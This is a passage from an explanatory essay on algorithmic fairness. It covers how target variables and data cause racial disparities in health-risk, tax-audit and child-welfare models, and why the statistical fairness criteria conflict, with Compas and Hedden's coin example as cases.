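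A data auditor could have found the overlapping ranges, and an objective reviewer could have questioned the cut-off at 500. But the team had given up on predicting dealers' decisions because CarCorp never had the data to do it, and neither reviewer could have learned that from the dataset or the code.

Guerdan and colleagues found similar habits among the data scientists they interviewed in education and health care. The interviewees judged a possible target by whether it measured the right thing, but also by how well they could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost, and whether it would work elsewhere. Several had a firm minimum for predictive performance but were more flexible about what the target measured, which favours targets that are easy to predict.

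One data scientist interviewed for a study of past projects was working on complications of diabetes and switched from predicting heart problems to predicting kidney problems, because heart problems were hard to predict from the available measurements. Some of those measurements were closely related to how kidney problems were defined, so predicting them successfully meant less. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and relied mainly on the interviewees' memories, so the study describes how such changes happen but can't show how common they are.

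Guerdan and colleagues don't want data scientists to give up this kind of improvisation, and some of their examples support that view. One interviewee needed to know how well pupils could read but had proper test scores from only a few schools. More testing would have taken time from lessons, so the interviewee estimated reading ability from how pupils handled an early lesson in a maths program, then checked the estimates against the existing scores. A reviewer could accept a substitute like that and still ask the team to list the targets it rejected, with a reason for each. CarCorp's list would have included dealers' decisions, rejected because too few dealers shared them.

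## Whether data or objective caused the disparities that have been measured

CarCorp halted its project before anyone could measure how each target would have affected borrowers. Researchers have made that comparison for two systems already in use, one in health care and one in tax enforcement. They kept the cases and features the same, changed the target variable and looked at whom the model selected. If a disparity shrinks under a new target, the old target was at least part of the cause. A reviewer can also run the opposite test, keeping the target and improving the data. Outsiders can rarely run either test, because they need the training data, the target and some better measure of what the organisation cares about.

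### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Many use commercial software to choose the patients, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically picked out patients with the top 3 per cent of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

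The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because poverty makes care harder to reach, and partly because of discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. Better cost data would not have helped, since a model that predicted cost perfectly would still have scored Black patients too low for their level of illness.

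To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Nobody retrained a model to produce this rise, although some accounts of the study attribute it to a change of label. The swap relied on how ill patients turned out to be in the year that the score was meant to predict, information that no model could have had when making the prediction.

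In a separate test, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's records without using race, varying only the label each model was trained to predict. The table describes the patients with the top 3 per cent of scores under each model.

| Target variable | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
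| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. Because nothing else about the models changed, this is strong evidence that the target caused much of the disparity. The model trained on illness was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. Anyone reviewing the objective would have to ask how much weight saving money deserves.

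The third result came from the tool's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept its sample, features and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. This is a reduction in unequal illness at a given score, so it can't be compared with the shares of Black patients in the other two results.

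Doctors at the hospital had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected little of the disparity. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with an expected 18.3 per cent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores.

This case can be cited in support of both auditing data and reviewing objectives. The cost records were accurate, but the model should not have been trained to predict cost, so the fault was in the objective. Yet Obermeyer and colleagues write that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm", by which they mean the labels. Fixing the fault also required data about illness, so an insurer that kept only bills could have recognised it without being able to fix it.

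### Whom the tax agency audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million tax returns from 2014. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They give a range because they could only estimate race.

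Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that the government pays through the tax system. A computer selects most of these returns for audit. Differences in how much tax people underpaid don't explain the gap, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who underpaid by similar amounts.

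The IRS keeps the details of its selection model confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues simulated several of their own. They used a set of audits in which the IRS picked taxpayers at random and checked almost every line of their returns. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because the sample includes people the IRS would not normally have suspected. The researchers ranked EITC returns in four ways and each time selected about the same share as the IRS does. In the table, "known" means that they ranked returns by what the random audits found, and "predicted" means that they used a model's estimate of those findings, based on information available before the audit.

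| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 |
| Largest total unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| Largest total unpaid tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |

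The objective determines which group faces more audits. Eligibility for credits often depends on children, and 26.6 per cent of Black claimants had claimed a child whom the auditors then disallowed, compared with 16.3 per cent of other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues think family structure is one reason, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from people, few of them Black, who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. Hidden income can leave more tax unpaid than a wrongly claimed credit, which has a maximum value, so a model designed to find the largest total of unpaid tax selects the people who hide income.

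In practice, the IRS seems to select returns according to the credit objective. Government documents describe its main program for choosing EITC returns as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and that program accounts for 78.5 per cent of the racial gap among claimants. The simulated model that predicted overclaimed credits produced nearly the same gap as the IRS.

The IRS could instead look for returns with any error, however small, so that few audits end without a change. The abstract of an earlier version of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* lists this among the policies that tend to raise the audit rate for Black taxpayers. The 2024 version makes a narrower comparison between models that predict how much credit a person overclaimed and models that predict whether the overclaim exceeds a set amount. It reports that this choice does not drive the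 disparity. Both findings can be true, because the second concerns only credits.

The table also allows a rough comparison of the effects of data and objective. Better data could at most provide perfect knowledge, which under the credit objective would shrink the gap from 1.75 points to 1.08, removing more than a third of it. Changing the objective while keeping the imperfect predictions would move the gap from 1.75 points to −1.26. The objective therefore mattered more, but it was not the whole cause.

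Elzayn and colleagues found a likely source of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child belongs on a taxpayer's return, and certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers are much more likely to lack the father's details. The labels may be faulty too. When a taxpayer doesn't answer an audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim, even if it was correct. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned in April 2024 that the IRS uses past audit results to plan new ones, and so might keep selecting the kinds of people who don't reply. IRS research has found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply.

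Switching the objective to total unpaid tax would not equalise audit rates. Under the predictive model, other claimants would face an audit almost four times as often as Black claimants. Someone would still have to decide whether that difference is fair, given who owes the largest sums.

Targeting total unpaid tax would also cost more. The IRS spends an average of $369.70 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and $23.09 to audit any other. Returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent of EITC audits, and the total cost would rise nearly tenfold. The extra unpaid tax uncovered would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would need enough trained staff to find it. When Elzayn and colleagues held the share of business returns fixed, the model targeting total unpaid tax selected more Black claimants than before, though still fewer than the models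 targeting credits.

### What the IRS has changed

The IRS has worked on both causes. In a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) said it had adjusted how its risk scores use information about where children live. It expected the change to reduce the disparity and increase the money found per audit. The IRS also got help from the Social Security Administration to fill in missing identity numbers for parents, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the agency. The IRS believes the missing numbers had probably raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers. Many fathers' numbers are still missing, especially those of Black and Hispanic fathers.

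In 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model, audited fewer EITC returns and developed two pilots. One pilot uses machine learning to better identify people who don't qualify for credits, so it keeps the old objective. The other looks for false business expenses and audits by post. That brings the objective closer to total unpaid tax and could avoid some of the expense of complex audits.

TIGTA found that the IRS had not set measurable goals for reducing the disparity. In September 2024 the Tax Administration Subcommittee, which advises the Treasury, had called the changes promising but said it lacked the data to judge whether they would work.

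Changing the objective has since become harder. The IRS has lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the share of refundable credits the IRS paid out improperly rose from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. The subcommittee had found that outside pressure over such payments influenced how IRS staff set their algorithms, so the rise may strengthen the case for targeting credits. In September, Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that middle-income taxpayers were still the least likely to face an audit, but a comparison by income can't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

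### Finding a bad target in the dataset

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health algorithm by questioning what it predicted, but a data auditor could also have found it. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) used AEquity to test a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data. Half of the patients were Black and half were white.

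AEquity estimates how many cases a model would need to learn what a group looks like. It does this by training an autoencoder, a model that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it, on larger and larger samples from the group and measuring how fast its errors shrink. The auditor gets separate estimates for the Black and white patients whom a given label marks as high-risk. If the two estimates differ, the label may be selecting different kinds of patients in each group.

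With total cost as the label, the estimates differed by 0.47 on the tool's logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many cases as the other. The tool detected no difference when the label was active chronic conditions. A developer who ran this test before building anything would have had good reason to avoid predicting cost.

This is a success for data auditing, but it depended on the dataset already containing a better label. AEquity compares the candidate labels it is given and selects the one on which the groups look most alike, which may not be the one worth predicting. For example, whether a patient was born in an even-numbered month would probably look much the same in both groups, but it would be useless for choosing who needs a nurse. Gulamali and colleagues also knew from the earlier study which label was at fault. They acknowledge that the tool can't identify the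 underlying cause of a bias, and that an auditor who finds a distorted label may need to obtain a new one from experts.

AEquity also helped with chest X-rays, where the target was an undisputed diagnosis. The researchers used it to choose which patients' images to add. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has a condition above a random patient who doesn't. For collapsed lung tissue, one model had scored 0.69 for white patients and 0.64 for Black patients. After they added the images, it scored 0.70 and 0.69. Results were weaker with a larger model. Its gap for pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, fell only from 7.4 points to 7.0, and for four of the nine findings the tool recommended no change to the mix of patients.

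### When more features make decisions worse

A reviewer who has found a bad target can't always replace it, but changing the features may help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the synthetic version of the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. The researchers trained two models on it to predict cost. One used all 150 available features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race.

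The smaller model was better at finding patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients. Both results held at every programme size the researchers tried. Past costs help a model predict future costs, but they also make its scores reflect spending more and illness less.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule about this. Suppose a model makes the best possible prediction of a proxy, and its developer adds a feature. The average squared error in predicting the *true* outcome then changes by

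*V* − 2 × *C*

*V* measures how far the new feature spreads the scores of people who otherwise look identical to the model. *C* is the covariance between those people's new scores and their true outcomes, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. The feature improves predictions only if *C* is more than half of *V*. If *C* is zero or negative, any feature that changes the scores makes predictions worse.

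Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in the north, where police catch three offenders in four, and the other in the south, where they catch one in four. The southerner has probably committed more offences. If the northerner has a 40 per cent chance of offending next year and the southerner 60 per cent, their chances of *arrest* are 30 and 15 per cent. A model that uses their district will predict those chances of arrest correctly but rank the two people in the wrong order for offending. If people like these are equally common in both districts, a model that doesn't use the district will give both a score of 22.5 per cent. *V* is then about 0.0056 and *C* is −0.0075, so adding the district raises the squared error by about 0.021.

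As with Isley and colleagues' admissions model, the worse model would score better in a test against the recorded labels. Arrest records don't show who offended without being caught, so an auditor couldn't discover the sign of *C* from them, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending when they tried the method on 25,918 felony arrests from one American county. Leaving out the location helped if they assumed that, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, and hurt if they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

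These results count against reviewing only the objective, because the smaller health model made better choices while still predicting cost. They also count against a data auditor's assumption that fuller records are always better. Both reviewers would need to know that cost was a poor measure of need before deciding which features to drop. When label errors are random and unrelated to anything about the person, extra features generally help, as most developers expect.

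### Both faults in one child-welfare system

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for evaluations of working systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments from the past decade. Much of their evidence, including two audits whose clients never released the reports, comes from their own organisation, Eticas.

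One of these concerned a Latin American government's model for finding children whose rights are at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables, and local offices received alerts about the top-scoring 5 per cent. Its developers had considered five possible targets. They chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, sometimes because the programme is full and sometimes because the agency never hears of them. The model therefore gave high scores to children who resembled the agency's past cases.

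The training data had a separate fault. The developers left out 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents, but the finished system scored them every month. Migrant children were probably under-represented too, since many had no national identity number. Adding all these children to the data would not have changed the model's target, and a better target would have done little to improve predictions for children missing from the data.

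The developers advertised an AUC of 0.94, which neither fault would necessarily have lowered. Only about 3 children in 1,000 entered the protection programme, so the model could score highly by correctly ranking the great majority who were never at risk. At the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about a quarter of the children who were later separated from their families.

Another Eticas audit found a disparity without establishing its cause. Robot Laura warns Brazilian hospitals about patients whose condition may get worse, and it was trained to predict death in hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 67.9 per cent of the men it flagged but only 39.3 per cent of the women. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend warning staff and recalibrating the scores near the cut-off, but they do not trace the gap to the training data, the training target or the choice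 of cut-off.

### How common each cause is

Researchers studied systems that affected many people or had already attracted complaints, and they needed owners who would give them access. The studies show that bad targets and bad data both cause disparities in systems that judge millions of people, but because the sample was not random, counting the cases would not reveal which cause is more common.

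The health study comes closest to showing how common this fault is. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged the ten most widely used health-risk tools by how well they predicted cost, so it is likely to affect much of that industry. The finding can't be applied to lenders and employers, because they use different targets.

Gaps in data are also usually easier to prove than bad targets. An auditor can often find a missing group by counting, as with the face-analysis benchmarks that contained few darker-skinned women. Proving that a target is bad usually requires a second measure to compare it with. The hospital had diagnoses and the IRS had random audits, but employers often have nothing comparable, so bad targets may be under-counted. The timing of a review can also affect which causes it finds. Eticas assessed thirteen systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific,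 most of them while the developers were still preparing their data, and several of its recommendations were about data. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, it suggested a better balance of men and women in the training set.

Even within one system, the data and the objective may not each account for a fixed share of the disparity. In the tax simulations, the effect of the objective depended on the quality of the information. Changing the objective moved the racial gap by about 3 percentage points when a model had to predict people's errors, but by only 2 points when the errors were known.

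Kasy's claim that most harm from AI comes from conflicts of interest would be even harder to test, because testing it requires knowing what the owners gain. The health algorithm's manufacturer helped correct its label after researchers pointed out the problem, so the original label looks more like a mistake than the result of a conflict of interest.

To estimate how common each cause is, researchers would need to draw systems at random from a full list and test each one with better data and with other targets. For Latin America, Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a list of 234 public-sector algorithms. The people who compiled it often couldn't find out who ran a system or whether it was still in use.

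## What each fairness criterion demands and why they conflict

Testing systems that way would also require researchers to agree on a measure of unfairness. Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. Elzayn and colleagues compared the share of each group that the IRS audited. Both measures are close to well-known fairness criteria, which are conditions that outcomes or errors must meet across groups. A system usually can't meet all the popular criteria at once, so a reviewer has to choose among them and give reasons.

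### Five criteria

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, and the model chooses 40 of them and 10 applicants who aren't qualified. In group B, 20 applicants are qualified, and the model chooses 16 of them and 4 who aren't.

Each criterion in the table requires some quantity to be the same for both groups. P(chosen | qualified) means the probability that the model chooses a person, given that the person is qualified.

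| Criterion | Quantity that must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(chosen) | 50% | 20% |
| Equal true positive rates | P(chosen \| qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| Equal false positive rates | P(chosen \| not qualified) | 20% | 5% |
| Equal precision (predictive parity) | P(qualified \| chosen) | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration | P(qualified \| score of *s*), which must equal *s* | depends on the scores | depends on the scores |

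Defenders of demographic parity think the people who receive a benefit should demographically resemble those who applied for it. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that many researchers reject this criterion because even a perfectly accurate model fails it whenever base rates differ, as they did for the lender in Hillside and Dockside.

Equal true positive rates give qualified people the same chance of an interview whichever group they belong to. This is the same as requiring equal false negative rates, or miss rates, because the two rates add up to 100 per cent. Equal false positive rates give unqualified people the same chance of an interview across groups. Researchers call the two requirements together "equalised odds". Loi, Herlitz and Heidari support both with the principle that people who are alike in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should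 have the same prospects, regardless of traits such as race.

Precision and calibration concern how far a prediction can be trusted. If 80 per cent of the people chosen from one group were qualified but only 60 per cent of those chosen from the other, an interviewer would have reason to trust the model's choices from the second group less. Calibration applies the same reasoning to every score, so 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 in each group should be qualified.

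All of these criteria except demographic parity compare predictions with a recorded outcome, so a system that predicts the wrong thing, as the health algorithm did, can still satisfy them.

A reviewer should also check the denominator of each percentage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as a share of everyone the model flagged. That quantity is 1 minus precision, and in the interview example it is 20 per cent for both groups. The usual definition divides by everyone who is not qualified, which gives 20 per cent for one group and 5 per cent for the other.

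### Why they conflict

The employer's model has equal precision and equal miss rates but unequal false positive rates. This follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate and PPV its precision. The model correctly chooses a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the whole group and wrongly chooses a share (1 − *p*) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio between the two. At 80 per cent, there is one wrong choice for every four right ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong choices for each right one. So

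(1 − *p*) × FPR = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × *p* × (1 − FNR)

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

A group's false positive rate equals its ratio of qualified to unqualified people, times (1 − precision) / precision, times (1 − miss rate). For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only the ratio of qualified to unqualified people can differ. Their false positive rates can then match only if their base rates match or the model never chooses an unqualified person. Hedden credits this result to Chouldechova (2017). Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a similar result for scores in 2016. They showed that unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a calibrated score can't have the same average for qualified people in both groups and also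 the same average for unqualified people in both.

The employer could try to equalise the false positive rates. To bring group A down to 5 per cent at the same precision, the model would have to select only 10 of its 50 qualified applicants. Group B can't reach 20 per cent at that precision, because even if the model selected all 20 qualified applicants, it could select only 5 unqualified ones, or 6.25 per cent of them. If the employer insists on 20 per cent, the model will select 16 qualified and 16 unqualified people from group B, and precision there will fall to 50 per cent.

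The theorem rules out equality on all three measures, but all three can still improve. If better information halved every kind of error, the model would choose 45 qualified and 5 unqualified people from group A, and 18 and 2 from group B. Precision would rise to 90 per cent and the miss rate would fall to 10 per cent in both groups. The false positive rates would fall to 10 per cent in group A and 2.5 per cent in group B, halving the gap between them.

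Replacing calibration with a weaker criterion can also avoid the conflict. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes one called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalised odds even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

### The Compas dispute

Most people in the field first learned of this conflict through Compas, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news website ProPublica reported that Compas was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white ones. It had also mistakenly labelled white defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants.

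Northpointe, the company behind Compas, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Flores and colleagues added that Black and white defendants with the same score had reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica was judging fairness by error rates, while its critics were using accuracy and calibration.

Both sides could be right because records showed a higher base rate of reoffending among Black defendants. When high-risk labels are equally precise for two groups, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate unless its miss rate is also high enough to offset the difference. The miss rate for Black defendants was lower, which raised their false positive rate further.

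The formula doesn't show whether those records were accurate. "Reoffending" in ProPublica's data meant a new arrest, so the base rates reflect what the police did as well as what defendants did. Green and Hu, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, also object to saying that fairness is impossible because statistical measures conflict.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Hedden tries to settle the matter with an imaginary case in which nobody could be treating anyone unfairly. Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the labeled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

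| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Printed chances | 12 coins at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 coins at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm meets calibration but fails the other four criteria, even though the base rates are equal. It fails them because every coin in room A is easier to predict than any coin in room B. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates can't in themselves make a prediction unfair, and that calibration is the only one of the eleven statistical criteria he considers that fairness might require. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

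In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is usually about what the judge should do. She considers the ratio of false positives to false negatives more important because it can reveal how a system balances the harm of jailing a harmless person against that of releasing a dangerous one. She argues that this balance should be the same for Black and white defendants. But base rates also affect the ratio, so she treats a difference between the groups' ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it.

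This measure also depends on whether it compares error counts or error rates. In the interview example, the model makes 10 errors of each kind in group A and 4 of each kind in group B, so the ratio of counts is 1 in both groups. Hedden states Hellman's criterion as a ratio of rates, which is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B.

Critics of Hedden reply that race is not like a randomly assigned room. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises one such reply, that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosophers Lazar and Stone think that worse performance for a disadvantaged group matters when it results from past injustice, even if the same gap between two rooms would not matter.

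Hedden accepts that race differs from the rooms in these ways, but he needs only one fair system with unequal error rates to show that fairness doesn't always require equal ones, and the coin example is such a system. He also accepts that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness. So he and Hellman would both advise a reviewer to find out what caused a gap in error rates before trying to remove it.

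Even a perfectly calibrated system may be unfair. Suppose the employer's model ignored everything about group B's applicants and gave each a score of 0.2. Since 20 of the 100 are qualified, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 the employer would interview none of them. Hedden says that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and Sharad Goel writes in a talk abstract, which appears in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, that calibration gives "little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

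### Reasons for choosing a criterion

A reviewer can start by asking who suffers from each kind of error. If the model selects people for interviews, a false positive does not harm the person selected. The qualified people it misses have the main complaint, so equal true positive rates matter most. If the same numbers describe fraud investigations, the 20 and 5 per cent are innocent people under investigation, and group A has the complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about Compas. A high false positive rate for Black defendants seems unfair if a high score leads to jail, but not if it leads to helpful services.

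The same error can also hurt one group more than another. Suppose catching an overpayment is worth €700 to the city and a needless check does €300 of harm to a household. A check is worthwhile if score × 700 is more than (1 − score) × 300, which is true when the score is above 0.3. If southern households are poorer and a needless check does them €700 of harm by delaying their rent, the threshold for them should be 0.5. Long has argued for setting different thresholds when the harm from errors differs between groups. Others would call the different thresholds themselves unfair.

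The reviewer also needs to know why base rates differ. If the records are wrong, error rates and precision calculated from them will be wrong too, which is a reason to correct the labels or use demographic parity instead. If the records are accurate but reflect past injustice, the choice is harder. Dockside residents might repay less often because employers once refused to hire them. Hellman argues that a lender who turns them away because they repay less often carries the injustice into a new area of their lives, which is a moral reason against refusing them, though other reasons can outweigh it. The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

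Comparing selection rates may start a legal argument about discrimination, but it can't settle it. Developers in the United States often use the "four-fifths rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of another's. In the interview example, group B's rate is only 40 per cent of group A's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it can flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, explain that under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice with unequal effects can still be lawful if a valid business necessity justifies it.

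An organisation can also survey the people it judges. Households could tell the city how much harm a needless investigation does, which the city's accounts don't record. But most residents have never faced an investigation, and a majority might accept errors that fall mainly on other people.

Welfare analysis starts from the good and harm a system does. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) recommends giving each good outcome a positive value and each bad one a negative value, maximising the total, and compensating people the system wrongly classified. A reader replied that compensation was appealing but unrealistic, and that a single total would hide the trade-offs. The city could answer the second objection by publishing figures like the €700 and €300 above. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) show that statistical criteria don't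 generally track people's welfare. They also find conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to freedom from envy, which usually means that nobody would rather be in someone else's position. A reviewer who defends equal error rates on welfare grounds would have to show that those conditions hold.

### Levelling down

A system can reach equality by making one group worse off without helping the other, which philosophers call levelling down. The employer could meet demographic parity by interviewing only 20 people from group A. At the same precision, 16 of them would be qualified, so 24 qualified people would lose their interviews and nobody in group B would gain one. The employer could instead interview 50 people from group B, but at most 4 of the 30 extra interviews would go to someone qualified.

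If the employer has exactly 70 interviews to give, it could offer 35 to each group. Some people in group B would then gain the interviews that people in group A lose, which would be redistribution, not levelling down. At most 4 of the 15 extra people from group B would be qualified.

Constraints can also hurt the groups they are meant to protect, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warned. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's point that, in criminal justice, equalising error rates could make predictions so much less accurate that communities of colour suffer more errors in total, even though their share of the errors is fairer.

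The city could avoid this by setting a limit instead of requiring equality. It could require that no district's false positive rate exceed 10 per cent, which gives developers no reason to investigate more innocent people in the north. Lazar and Stone's account also avoids the problem. They call a model unfair to a disadvantaged group only if developers could improve its predictions for that group without unreasonably worsening them for others. Strict equality still makes sense where people value being treated alike for its own sake. At an airport, for example, everyone's bag goes through the scanner, although some passengers pose less risk than others.

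A fairness constraint can also raise approvals for both groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study of American mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. After the researchers added a constraint, the model approved 12,494 Black applicants, up from 4,722, and 157,679 other applicants, up from 148,611. The labels recorded whether lenders had approved each application, so a false positive was an application that the model approved but the lender had refused. False positives rose by 362 per cent, but this figure doesn't show how many of the extra borrowers would have failed to repay.

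### What fairness costs

A fairness constraint rules out some of the available models, so it can't raise the best accuracy achievable against the recorded labels. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concluded in 2017 that common fairness constraints on risk scores would sacrifice some public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give two reasons for doubt. Developers can often find several models that are about equally accurate, some less discriminatory than others. More importantly, if the labels are biased, a model can become more accurate about the truth while matching the labels less closely.

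Cofone also argues in a 2025 draft that equalised odds and equal precision can't conflict with accuracy because they are defined in terms of it. This argument is weak because those criteria require a model to be *equally* accurate in some respect for each group, and a model can have equal error rates without being accurate, as a coin toss does.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used Compas data to test what is lost when models must meet fairness constraints. They trained models with and without the constraints, using a version of the method by Agarwal and colleagues that turns constraints into weights. They then compared the predictions for 621 Black and 623 other defendants with records of who was rearrested within two years. The table is calculated from their results.

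| Model | Labelled high-risk (Black / other) | Labelled high-risk but not rearrested | Rearrested but labelled low-risk | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, no constraint | 218 / 82 | 90 | 231 | 74.2% |
| With demographic parity | 14 / 9 | 3 | 421 | 65.9% |
| Second model, no constraint | 296 / 135 | 141 | 151 | 76.5% |
| With equalised odds | 156 / 63 | 39 | 261 | 75.9% |

The model with demographic parity achieved near-equality by labelling almost nobody high-risk. Labelling everyone low-risk would have been 64.5 per cent accurate, so the model had lost nearly all of its ability to predict rearrest.

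Equalised odds did much better. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, and among people who were not rearrested, the racial gap in high-risk labels fell from 17 percentage points to 5. But the model labelled half as many people high-risk, which led to 102 fewer false positives and 110 more false negatives. Raising the threshold for everyone might have had a similar effect, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai don't report that comparison.

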